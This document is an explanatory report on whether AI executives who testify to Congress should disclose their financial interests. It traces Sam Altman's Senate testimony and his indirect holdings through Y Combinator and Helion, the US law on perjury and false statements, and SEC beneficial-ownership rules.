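# Disclosure of financial interests by AI executives who testify to legislators

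## How hearings work and what a witness risks by misleading one

Legislators who draft laws on artificial intelligence regularly ask the people who run AI companies for advice. These executives know the technology well, and many of them own part of the companies that the law would govern, or part of other companies that trade with them. Disclosure of financial interests means telling legislators and the public about such holdings when giving the advice. The debate is over how much disclosure a legislature should require, and in particular whether witnesses should have to reveal wealth held in funds, trusts and partnerships as well as shares in their own names. This report deals mainly with the United States Congress.

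Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed his advice to Congress. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable AI models. Two years later he returned to the Senate with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and the group asked for light regulation. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" and doubted that the government's standards institute needed to write AI standards. Stanciuc (2026), citing people familiar with his message, reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that he returned to Washington in June 2026 to urge Congress to pay for more testing of AI models at the Department of Commerce, but not to make companies win approval before releasing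 one. He made this case in private, and Semafor listed meetings with the party leaders in Congress and with Senator Bernie Sanders, but no hearing.

Each of these policies would affect who makes money. Getting a licence takes a company time, and the requirement may also keep smaller rivals out. A voluntary test doesn't delay anything the company wants to sell. These effects give a listener a reason to ask what the adviser owns, even if the advice is sincere.

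### From the invitation to the printed record

Witnesses need a committee's invitation to testify, and committee staff often interview candidates first. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, committees generally try to hear a range of views but may decide to hear only particular ones. In both chambers, a majority of a committee's minority-party members can demand at least one day with witnesses of their choice. Senators seldom invoke this rule formally; the two parties usually agree on the witness list. Most invited witnesses accept, because a hearing offers them a public platform. A committee can subpoena those who refuse, though subpoenas are most common in investigations. An executive who testifies at a hearing on AI policy has therefore usually chosen to be there.

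The witness next prepares a written statement. Senate rules require it at least a day before the hearing, except at the Appropriations Committee, and individual committees usually want it 24 to 72 hours ahead. The House expects advance statements "to the greatest extent practicable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The House publishes the statements no later than the day after the witness appears. House witnesses from outside government also submit a disclosure form, which covers certain public and foreign money, as well as roles such as directorships, but not shareholdings.

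Witnesses largely decide what else goes into the statement. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, gave the Senate Commerce Committee four pages on the promise of AI, the falling cost of using it, the $500 billion Stargate infrastructure project and his first computer. The pages do not mention his investments.

At the hearing, witnesses summarise their statements aloud, often as a panel and sometimes under oath. Any senator or House committee chair can swear in a witness. The Congressional Research Service's companion guide to testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), notes that most Senate committees rarely ask for an oath at legislative hearings, which consider possible laws. Oaths are more usual when a committee is investigating something or considering a nominee. An older Congressional Research Service guide (2015) described the same practice in the House, except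 in some committees that traditionally swear in every witness. Lima-Strong's transcript of the May 2025 Commerce Committee hearing shows no oath between the chair's introduction of the four executives and Altman's opening remarks.

House rules then give every committee member five minutes to question each witness. The Senate has no such chamber-wide rule, but several of its committees have adopted one. Members usually alternate between the parties, by seniority or order of arrival, and staff often draft their questions. The five minutes include the answers, so a member who gets a vague reply must decide whether to pursue it or move on to the next topic. House committees can allow longer rounds, up to an hour for chosen members, and can let staff ask some of the questions.

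Senators often send witnesses written questions after a hearing, and the committee can print the replies with the transcript. If someone notices a problem with an answer that went unchallenged at the hearing, senators can use these questions to follow up on it.

### What a witness may own

Equity is ownership of part of a company, usually in the form of shares. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price set in advance. If an executive has an option to buy 10,000 shares at $10 each and the price rises to $50, the option is worth roughly $400,000. An executive who holds only options can truthfully say "I own no shares" and still gain when the price rises.

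Shares or options in a person's own name are a direct holding. An indirect holding is an economic stake held through a fund, trust, partnership or relative. In the technology industry, the usual vehicle is the venture fund, a pool of money that buys stakes in young companies. Its general partner runs the fund, chooses the investments and normally votes the shares. Its limited partners put in most of the money and share the gains. If a witness is a limited partner with 5% of a fund that owns 2% of an AI company, the witness's economic share of the company is 0.1%. If the company is worth $10 billion, that share is worth $10 million before the fund takes its fees, and the witness's name need not appear on the company's list of shareholders. Altman's statement to the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI raised questions about this kind of holding.

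A witness may also have a stake in a company that does business with the witness's employer, such as a supplier of chips or electricity. The employer's decisions can raise the value of that stake even if the witness owns no part of the employer.

A conflict of interest arises when someone whose judgment others rely on also stands to gain from one answer over another. Having one doesn't mean that the person's judgment was bad. The person can disclose the interest, which informs listeners but leaves the interest in place; recuse themselves from the decision; or divest, usually by selling the interest. Recusal suits people who make decisions, such as judges and officials, rather than witnesses. A committee that excluded every witness with a stake in AI would also not hear from most of the people who build it. Divestment would be a lot to require for an afternoon's testimony. People most often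 propose disclosure for witnesses, largely because it requires the least of them.

### The penalties for lying

Federal criminal law already covers witnesses who lie outright to Congress. The oldest of the general statutes is the perjury law, section 1621 of Title 18 of the US Code. It applies to a person who takes an oath and then willfully states something material that the person does not believe to be true. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out the elements. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or could influence, the body that hears it; prosecutors need not show that it changed anyone's mind. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An unsworn witness who speaks falsely at a legislative hearing does not commit this crime, because it requires an oath or its equivalent.

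Section 1001, the general false-statement law, applies even to witnesses who are not under oath and carries the same five-year maximum sentence in ordinary cases. It covers false statements, false documents, and the concealment of a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". A later correction does not undo the offence, although a quick correction may help the defence argue that the falsehood was not material.

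Section 1001 applies more narrowly to Congress than to federal agencies. It covers administrative matters, including any document that a law, rule or regulation requires someone to submit to Congress. It also covers an "investigation or review" that a committee or other congressional body conducts under its proper authority. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law did not cover a false statement to a Capitol Police officer, because the statement had nothing to do with Congress's power to investigate or review. The Congressional Research Service says in general terms that the statute reaches congressional hearings. A hearing on how AI companies behave easily fits the word "investigation". A hearing on the wording of a bill fits it less well, though one could call it a "review", and a private conversation in a senator's office is harder still to fit under either term.

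### The Swiss bank account

The leading case on evasive testimony arose from a bankruptcy. Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962 and later sought an arrangement with its creditors. At a hearing in 1966, Bronston was under oath when a creditor's lawyer asked him, "Do you have any bank accounts in Swiss banks, Mr. Bronston?" He answered, "No, sir." The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

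Bronston's answers were true. He had no Swiss account by 1966, and his company had once had one in Zurich. But he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, until June 1964, with deposits and cheques of more than $180,000. His answer about the company left the impression that he had never had a personal Swiss account. A jury convicted him of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the verdict.

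The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that his answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade". But the perjury statute punishes witnesses for stating what they do not believe, and Burger would not extend it to what a true statement implies. He put the burden on the questioner, who could have exposed the evasion with one more question. He also worried that witnesses would be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them over an implication.

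*Bronston* protects a witness who answers a slightly different question from the one asked, but it offers little protection to one who greatly understates a number. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says five. The Supreme Court doubted that such an answer is even technically true, because it responds to a specific question with a number that is far too low. On that reasoning, the ruling would do little for a witness who owns stakes in ten AI companies and answers "two" when a senator asks how many.

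Burger's remedy also depends on a questioner with the time and knowledge to follow up. A bankruptcy lawyer can press a witness for as long as it takes, but a member of Congress with five minutes and four other topics often cannot, and may not know enough about venture funds to notice that a reply about shares has left something out. Written questions after the hearing and extended rounds of questioning partly compensate for these limits.

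### Half-truths and silence

Fraud law is harsher on half-truths than perjury law, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote to *Bronston*. The footnote quoted the explanation that a swindler "selects and arranges the representations", whereas lawyers largely control what comes out in court. A congressional witness is in both positions, since the witness alone decides what goes into the prepared statement and the members then decide what to ask. Perjury law treats the two alike, so *Bronston* protects a sworn statement that is true but selective, whether it was prepared or given in answer to a question.

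Whether a false-statement law covers half-truths depends on its wording. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told the people collecting its debts that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. Prosecutors charged him under section 1014, which forbids false statements meant to influence federal bank regulators, and he served four months in prison (Howe, *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges*). The lower courts had reasoned that a misleading statement was enough. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), all nine justices of the US Supreme Court disagreed, because "false" means not true and some misleading statements are true. One example of such a statement from the argument was a surgeon telling a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients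 died.

Context still matters under the Court's ruling, so a precise question can turn a misleading answer into a false one. Thompson himself conceded that his words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $269,000?" The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether a jury could find his actual statements false.

*Thompson* does not settle the meaning of section 1001, which covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones. But the law firm Cadwalader warned in a memo, *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability*, that the decision could affect cases under similar statutes. Prosecutors would now find it harder to argue that a congressional witness violated section 1001 by telling a half-truth.

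Prosecutors would do better with section 1505, which makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry or investigation by either chamber or its committees. John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, was convicted under it for preparing false documents for Congress and testifying falsely to it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, an appeals court reversed those convictions in 1991 because the word "corruptly" was too vague as applied to what he did. Congress responded in 1996 by defining the word. Under the US Code (2021), "corruptly" now means acting with an improper purpose, and it includes "making a false or misleading statement" and withholding or concealing information. So a true but misleading answer can be a crime if it obstructs a congressional inquiry and prosecutors can prove the improper purpose. Purpose is hard to prove,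 and a witness who doesn't mention a holding that nobody asked about can offer many innocent reasons.

Prosecutions are rare, and most of those under section 1505 concern proceedings before federal agencies, not Congress. To illustrate how section 1001 applies to congressional investigations, the Congressional Research Service cites the cases of Roger Stone, a political adviser who lied to a House committee investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, and David Bowser, a congressional chief of staff who misled an ethics inquiry. Neither they nor Poindexter were outside experts advising on a bill.

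Section 1001 punishes concealment, but courts also require prosecutors to show that the defendant had a legal duty to reveal the fact, a condition that is not in the statute's text. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the government agreed that "there must be a legal duty". A general ethical obligation is not enough. Another appeals court held that federal employees' broad duty to report waste and fraud could not support a conviction. That court said a statute or regulation is enough if it requires someone to disclose "specific information to a particular person or entity".

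An executive who falsely denies a financial holding when a committee asks about it may face prison. If nobody asks, the executive can normally stay silent about it without breaking the law, even if the members would have wanted to know. The criminal law prohibits witnesses from lying, but a legislature that wants them to volunteer their financial interests must write a separate rule requiring it.

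## What Sam Altman told the Senate about his holdings, and what came out later

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, a senator asked Altman about his own money. According to the official U.S. Senate transcript, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had invited the witnesses to say which rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences for any AI effort above a certain scale, safety tests that models would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, to laughter, and offered to recommend other people.

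Senator Kennedy asked Altman, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman answered, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy said "Really?" and Altman said yes. Kennedy told him that he needed a lawyer or an agent. Kennedy's turn ended after Altman replied, "I'm doing this because I love it."

Altman brought up equity himself, minutes after proposing a law that would govern his company, and the remark reassured the senators that he had little to gain from the law. His answer also covered less than Kennedy's question. "A lot of money" could refer to a person's whole fortune, beyond a salary and shares in one company. Two years earlier, Altman had put $375 million into a single energy company, according to GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle. Kennedy had just been asking about jobs, so Altman may have thought the question was about his pay at OpenAI,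 in which case "no" was a fair answer. But Kennedy's advice to find an agent suggests he thought Altman had no financial stake in the company's success.

### The stake through Y Combinator

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of the industry's claims, testified on the same panel. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman, Marcus wrote that Altman's statement to Kennedy was "only half the truth". He had found that Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders, and that Y Combinator owned a stake in OpenAI. He had not found that Altman held any stake in OpenAI directly. Altman was president of Y Combinator when an offshoot of the firm provided OpenAI's early funding in 2016. Marcus concluded that Altman must have known about the connection and should have disclosed it.

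Marcus guessed that the interest might be worth tens of millions of dollars. Gruber tried to find its size in 2026, and a contact who knew several OpenAI investors told him that Y Combinator owned about 0.6% of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about $5.1 billion. The 0.6% figure comes from one unnamed person, and it covers Y Combinator's whole stake, of which Altman would receive only a part. Before fees, a 1% share of that stake would be worth about $51 million, and a 5% share about $256 million.

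These sums also depend on the legal form of Altman's interest. Marcus described a stake in Y Combinator itself, and the owners of an investment firm usually receive part of the profits on money invested by others. Altman has since described himself as a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund, which would entitle him only to the gains on his own share of that fund.

Some news reports treated the stake as a revelation when Altman confirmed it in court in May 2026. iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), for instance, described him as admitting it "for the first time ever". Marcus had published the fact more than two years earlier, and the testimony added Altman's confirmation under oath. Senators at the May 2023 hearing could not have read Marcus's post, but a legislator who looked into Altman's finances after December 2023 could have found the connection.

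### A fund in his name and a possible grant of shares

Altman also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which launched in late 2021 and invests in other companies that build AI products. In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, the fund reported $175 million in commitments, and its investments included the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey. Axios (2024) reported the following February that the fund belonged to Altman and not to OpenAI or its nonprofit foundation. Its limited partners were outsiders such as Microsoft.

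OpenAI said it had put the fund "in Sam's name" because it wanted to start quickly and this was the easiest way, given the company's unusual structure. It called the arrangement temporary and said Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

A person can legally own a fund without having a financial interest in it, because contracts can give one person control and send all the profits to others. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman controlled the Startup Fund but could not profit from it. A limited partner in a Y Combinator fund, by contrast, can profit from the fund but does not control it. Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund did not make his statement to Kennedy untrue, since the fund held shares in other companies and none in OpenAI. But he did legally own a fund whose portfolio companies would be affected by AI legislation.

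The question of direct equity came up again in September 2024, when OpenAI was considering turning its business arm into a for-profit benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of a stake. The usual reasoning is that a chief executive who owns shares will work to raise their value. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in a statement printed by Fortune (2024) that directors had discussed paying Altman in equity but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. Three days later, a second Fortune (2024) article described a plan under consideration to give him 7% of the company, a stake that could be worth more than $10 billion.

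Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) confirmed that Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI in May 2026. At the company's $852 billion valuation, a 7% grant would be worth nearly $60 billion. An executive who might receive such a grant can truthfully say "I have no equity" and still have a strong reason to care what the company will be worth in a year. How strong depends on how likely the grant is, and the public record contains discussion of a grant but no decision.

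### Fusion power at the 2025 hearing

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he was chairman of Helion Energy, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. GeekWire reported that he became chairman in 2015, soon after recruiting Helion into Y Combinator, and that he invested $375 million of the $500 million Helion raised in a 2021 funding round. He remained on the board until March 2026. In 2024, OpenAI had signed an agreement with Helion that gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in the future.

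The senators talked about energy for much of the hearing, because data centres use so much electricity. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, praised a deal between Microsoft and a fusion company in Everett and said Altman might talk about it. She may have known of his connection to the company. In his opening remarks, Altman linked his childhood computer to founding OpenAI and "getting to work on companies like Helion", but he did not say what his work on Helion was.

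Senator Ted Budd then asked how federal policy could encourage AI development in the United States, and Altman said he could think of no more important long-term strategic investment for the country than energy. He told Senator John Curtis that natural gas would probably supply most of the extra power in the short term, and that he also hoped for "advanced nuclear fission and fusion".

After the hearing, Cantwell sent Altman two written questions that related to his own finances. In one, she asked what OpenAI was investing in energy sources "such as fusion". The reply mentioned OpenAI's work with the national laboratories and its efforts to use less power. In the other, she asked how the government could help private companies scale up fusion. Altman answered that public support for research and pilot projects "can be crucial" while companies look for ways to raise capital. He added that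 OpenAI was in "early explorations with a range of fission and fusion companies". Neither answer mentioned Helion, the 2024 agreement or Altman's investment.

Altman also did not mention his stake or his chairmanship at the hearing itself, as Lima-Strong's transcript confirms, and no senator asked him about his investments. He did acknowledge a commercial interest in OpenAI's products. While arguing that American companies needed to win customers as well as build good models, he said that he was "talking my book a little bit", a finance phrase for promoting what one already owns.

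Altman named Helion in his 2025 testimony, but the word "work" did not tell senators that he chaired the company and owned a large part of it. He may well have invested in fusion because he believed in it, and he had good reason to share that opinion with senators. The omission still seems more serious than the one in 2023, because he was recommending public support for an industry in which he had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. His Y Combinator interest was passive and probably a small part of his wealth.

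### The cross-examination in Oakland

The fullest account of Altman's holdings came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and wanted to control it himself. Altman testified before a jury in federal court in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026.

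Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman for not telling the Senate about his interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund. Altman agreed that he hadn't mentioned it, but said he thought people understood well enough what being "a passive owner" in venture funds involves. Molo asked whether Altman had taken Kennedy for "a very sophisticated investor". The exchange appears in AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

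Altman's defence is somewhat persuasive. A limited partner may not follow a fund's investments closely, and someone with money in many funds probably owns small stakes in hundreds of companies. In business, people who say they have no equity in a company usually mean they hold no shares or options in it. Altman's statement was true in that sense, and under the *Bronston* ruling a true but incomplete answer is not perjury. TechCrunch accepted that the answer was "technically accurate".

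The defence is weaker on two points. Altman had run Y Combinator when its offshoot funded OpenAI, so he was better placed than an ordinary passive investor to know what the fund owned. Nothing in the transcript suggests that Kennedy understood the distinction. He reacted with surprise and asked for confirmation, which Altman gave without qualification. If senators generally knew that investors like Altman hold indirect stakes, Kennedy would have had less reason to be surprised.

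The claims in Musk's lawsuit included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled a senator, although the question affected his credibility as a witness, so a verdict for either side would not answer it.

### Nine companies that dealt with OpenAI

Molo also showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested, with the value of each stake at the end of 2025. The largest stake was in Helion. GeekWire reported that it was worth about $1.65 billion and amounted to roughly a third of the company. Altman also held $633 million of Stripe, which makes financial software, $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs, and $3.2 million of the chip maker Cerebras. He had sold his shares in the social media company Reddit, which were worth more than $600 million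 when it went public in 2024. The other four companies were the workplace software company Lattice, the device maker Humane, the AI software maker Software Applications and the drug company Formation Bio.

Reuters reported that Altman's stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI totaled more than $2 billion, but the three largest alone come to about $2.5 billion. Forbes estimated his fortune at $4 billion. If both sets of figures are right, more than half of his fortune was in those companies. His Helion stake alone was probably worth far more than the Y Combinator interest that dominated the questions about his Senate testimony. For the two to be worth the same, he would have needed to own about a third of the stake Y Combinator is thought to hold in OpenAI.

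Stakes of this kind are counterparty holdings, and a deal can enrich the holder even if the employer gains little. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the $5.4 billion at which investors had last valued it. On paper, the deal would have raised the value of a one-third stake from $1.8 billion to more than $11 billion. Helion has no revenue and has not yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially, so its value depends heavily on what investors and future customers believe about it, and a commitment from OpenAI would affect what they believe.

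The size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of an executive's financial interest in the other company. OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras was worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was a small fraction of his wealth. Helion, his largest known investment, had not delivered any electricity to OpenAI. A list of companies without the values of his stakes would not have shown this difference.

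The list was also limited to companies with which OpenAI had already dealt. The nine companies on it did not include the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which Altman was an investor through his family office, a private firm that manages one family's money. GeekWire noted that, according to another *Wall Street Journal* report, Altman had approached Stoke in the summer of 2025 about a partnership to put data centres in space.

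### Altman's account of his conflicts

Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He said he had not signed the 2024 agreement with Helion and was "recused from it on both sides." Helion's spokesperson also said Altman had recused himself, and that he had left its board to let the two companies explore future partnerships. Altman knew of another agreement between them in March 2026 but said he did not know its details.

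When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which leaves out the earlier stages of a deal. Altman testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also agreed that securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, including while he chaired Helion. An executive who suggests a supplier and recommends it to the board has influenced the result, even if others approve the contract.

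Altman took a larger part in OpenAI's $200 million deal to use Reddit's data. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman said the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the background best. Others were in the room with him, and the board kept the power to approve the final terms. He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal". Arrangements like this can protect a company from a bad bargain, but they don't inform anyone outside it. A senator listening to Altman in May 2025 would not have learned of his financial interest in fusion from OpenAI's board minutes.

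Altman also testified that he donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit at the start and gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He has said repeatedly that he has no direct stake in OpenAI. Molo attacked Altman's honesty more widely, citing former colleagues who had called him deceptive. After the cross-examination, Altman's lawyers responded with a brief complaining that Molo had presented "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. Altman himself confirmed in court the Y Combinator interest and the stake in Helion.

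### Greg Brockman's stakes

Brockman's finances came out at the same trial, about a week before Altman testified. He disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion. He also held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed, and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

Listeners expect a co-founder to have a stake in OpenAI, and a question about equity would reveal Brockman's. His share of the family fund is less obvious. It gives him a reason to want Altman's outside investments to do well, and it complicates recusal. If Altman stands aside from a deal with a company that the fund owns, and Brockman takes over the negotiations, Brockman still gains when that company does. Whether this has happened depends on what the fund owns and who handled each deal.

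Altman said in his 2025 statement that Brockman had also testified to Congress, in 2016, at the first hearing on AI that Senator Ted Cruz convened.

### Requests from Congress and the states

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform began an inquiry before Altman took the stand. On 8 May 2026, its chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they have invested (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The letter cited the proposed investment in Helion, Brockman's ties to Altman, and press reports that OpenAI's earlier board had known little about Altman's investments when it removed him in 2023. The new board had set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest, but OpenAI had not disclosed the details. The reports about the earlier board are hard to reconcile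 with Altman's claim of full disclosure, unless he meant disclosure to the directors who came later.

Comer asked OpenAI for a briefing on how it identifies conflicts, its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and documents about the audit committee, all by 22 May. He did not directly request a list of Altman's holdings, though the audit committee's papers might contain one. His stated concern was the use of charitable funds, and he wrote that the results might inform new laws on nonprofits and startups. The letter doesn't mention the Senate testimony of 2023 or 2025, or discuss what executives should tell Congress when they testify.

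On the day of the cross-examination, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". The commission declined to comment. Like Comer, the attorneys general treated Altman's outside investments as a matter for OpenAI's donors and future shareholders. Neither he nor they made their request on behalf of the senators who had taken Altman's advice, though those senators also had reason to want the answer.

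### Five kinds of holding

Altman's and Brockman's holdings fall into five kinds. Read literally, the statement "I have no equity in OpenAI" rules out only one of them.

| Kind | Example | What the holder has | Could the holder truthfully say "I have no equity in OpenAI"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the witness's own company | Brockman's shares in OpenAI | Profit if OpenAI's value rises | No |
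| Stake through a fund | Altman's interest through Y Combinator | Profit, but no say over the shares | Yes, though many listeners would be misled |
| Control without profit | The OpenAI Startup Fund, while Altman owned it | Legal control; no profit, by OpenAI's account | Yes |
| Counterparty holding | Altman's third of Helion | Profit if a deal with OpenAI raises the other company's value | Yes |
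| Possible future equity | The 7% grant under consideration in 2024 | Nothing until the board makes the grant | Yes |

Some holdings are of more than one kind. Brockman's share of the family fund is a stake through a fund, and it is also a counterparty holding if the fund owns a company that deals with OpenAI. Altman's chairmanship of Helion was a fiduciary position, which would have required him to act in the company's interests even if he had owned no shares. Holdings also change over time. Altman owned Reddit shares when he took part in the negotiations with Reddit but no longer had them by the end of 2025, so a form covering only current investments would miss them in 2026.

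## Beneficial ownership in securities law

American securities law already makes many executives publish what they own. Anyone can read the reports on EDGAR, a free online database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. A committee could start there to learn about a witness's holdings. But Congress designed these rules to protect investors, who need to know who might take over a company and whether insiders are profiting from private information. Legislators taking advice on a bill are instead concerned with how much money the adviser stands to make.

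### Control and profit

In 1968 Congress was worried about investors who quietly bought enough shares to take control of a company, so it required large shareholders to identify themselves. A buyer could have avoided this by keeping the shares in someone else's name. The SEC's Rule 13d-3 therefore defines a beneficial owner as anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a security, through any kind of arrangement. The rule's current text appears in eCFR's *§ 240.13d-3 Determination of beneficial owner*.

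The rule also counts shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days. An executive who can exercise options next month beneficially owns the underlying shares now, but options that vest in a year don't count. The 60-day limit does not apply to someone who acquires the right in order to influence control of the company. A person who sets up a trust or proxy as part of a scheme to evade the reporting rules remains the beneficial owner.

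Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets a company recover the profit that insiders make by buying and selling its shares within six months. Insiders are the company's directors, its officers and anyone with more than 10% of a class of its shares. Applying the law requires knowing who profits, so the test in Rule 16a-1, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), is pecuniary interest, the opportunity "to profit or share in any profit" from a transaction in the security.

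Rule 16a-1 confusingly uses "beneficial owner" in two senses. The first, based on the power to vote or sell shares, determines whether someone has passed the 10% threshold, and the second, based on pecuniary interest, determines which shares an insider must then report. The same person often counts as the beneficial owner of shares under one definition but not the other.

| Holder | Beneficial owner under Rule 13d-3? | Pecuniary interest under Rule 16a-1? |
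|---|---|---|
| General partner of a fund | Yes, of all the fund's shares, if the partner can vote or sell them | Yes, in a proportionate part of the shares |
| Passive limited partner | No | Probably not |
| Trust | The trustee, if the trustee can vote or sell the shares; also anyone who can revoke the trust within 60 days and take them back | Depends on who benefits from the trust and who controls its investments |
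| Spouse | Only if the spouses share the power to vote or sell | Yes, if they live together, unless the insider rebuts the presumption |

Rule 16a-1 measures a general partner's pecuniary interest in a fund's holdings by the partner's share of the fund's profits or of its capital, whichever is larger. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of a company's shares, and its general partner contributed 2% of the capital but receives 20% of the profits. The partner's pecuniary interest is 20%, or $200 million. Under Rule 13d-3, the same partner beneficially owns the full $1 billion. More than one person can beneficially own the same shares. A legal guide, *§ 5.10 Reporting of Fund Positions*, notes that both the firm managing a fund and the people who run that firm may count as beneficial owners of the fund's holdings.

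The status of limited partners is less clear. They share in a fund's profits, so the general definition of pecuniary interest seems to fit them. But for partnerships, the rule's list of indirect interests includes only the general partner's share of the holdings. The rule also excludes shareholders of "a corporation or similar entity" who neither control it nor have a say in its investments, and a passive limited partner is in much the same position. Investors in ordinary mutual funds are clearly exempt.

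Rule 16a-1 requires insiders to report a family member's shares only if they live in the same household. A brother and sister who run a company together but live apart do not have to report each other's shares. An insider can report a relative's shares while formally denying beneficial ownership of them.

### An $80 million interest that no form covers

Suppose a fund owns 1% of an AI company worth $800 billion, a stake of $8 billion. A limited partner with 1% of the fund then has $80 million at stake, before fees, and gains $8 million if the company's value rises by 10%. This person is not a beneficial owner under Rule 13d-3, whatever the size of the interest, because they cannot vote or sell the fund's shares.

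Suppose the limited partner also runs the AI company, which is public. The table of executives' shareholdings in the company's filings follows Rule 13d-3, so it omits the $80 million. The chief executive's own insider reports follow Rule 16a-1 and probably omit it too, because the chief executive is a passive investor in the fund. The chief executive could fill in every form correctly without disclosing the $80 million.

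The opposite case is someone who manages a charitable fund that owns 6% of the same company. The manager votes the shares and decides when to sell them, but all the gains go to charity. Under Rule 13d-3, the manager is the beneficial owner of $48 billion of stock and has to report it. A reader who took "owner" in its everyday sense would think the manager was one of the richest people in the world. Altman's position at the OpenAI Startup Fund was similar, if OpenAI described it correctly.

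Both results make sense in a law about takeovers, because the manager could help decide who runs the company and the limited partner could not. They are nearly the reverse of what a legislator needs to know when judging whether a witness will gain from a bill. The manager's duty to the fund might still influence the advice, but the limited partner's $80 million interest is a personal reason to prefer one answer.

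### When someone has to report

An investor who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must file Schedule 13D. The form covers who the buyer is, where the money came from and what the buyer intends to do. Investors who don't want to influence control of the company can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G. Amendments by the SEC (2023), effective in February 2024, cut the deadline for a first Schedule 13D from ten days to five business days. Under SEC staff guidance, people who already held their shares when the company registered them instead have until 45 days after the end of the calendar quarter.

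Because the threshold is a percentage, a very large holding in a very large company can fall below it. If an $800 billion company has a single class of shares, an investor can own almost $40 billion of it without filing either schedule.

Directors and officers must report their holdings, however small, on Form 3 when they take up the role. They must normally report each later purchase or sale on Form 4 within two business days. Officers include the president, the finance chief and anyone else with a significant policy-making function, whatever their title.

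Companies must also disclose ownership under Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what corporate filings must contain. Item 403 requires a table of the shares beneficially owned by each director, each of the highest-ranking and best-paid executives, and each holder of more than 5%. The table appears in the prospectus when a company first sells shares to the public. After that, it usually appears once a year in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote at the annual meeting.

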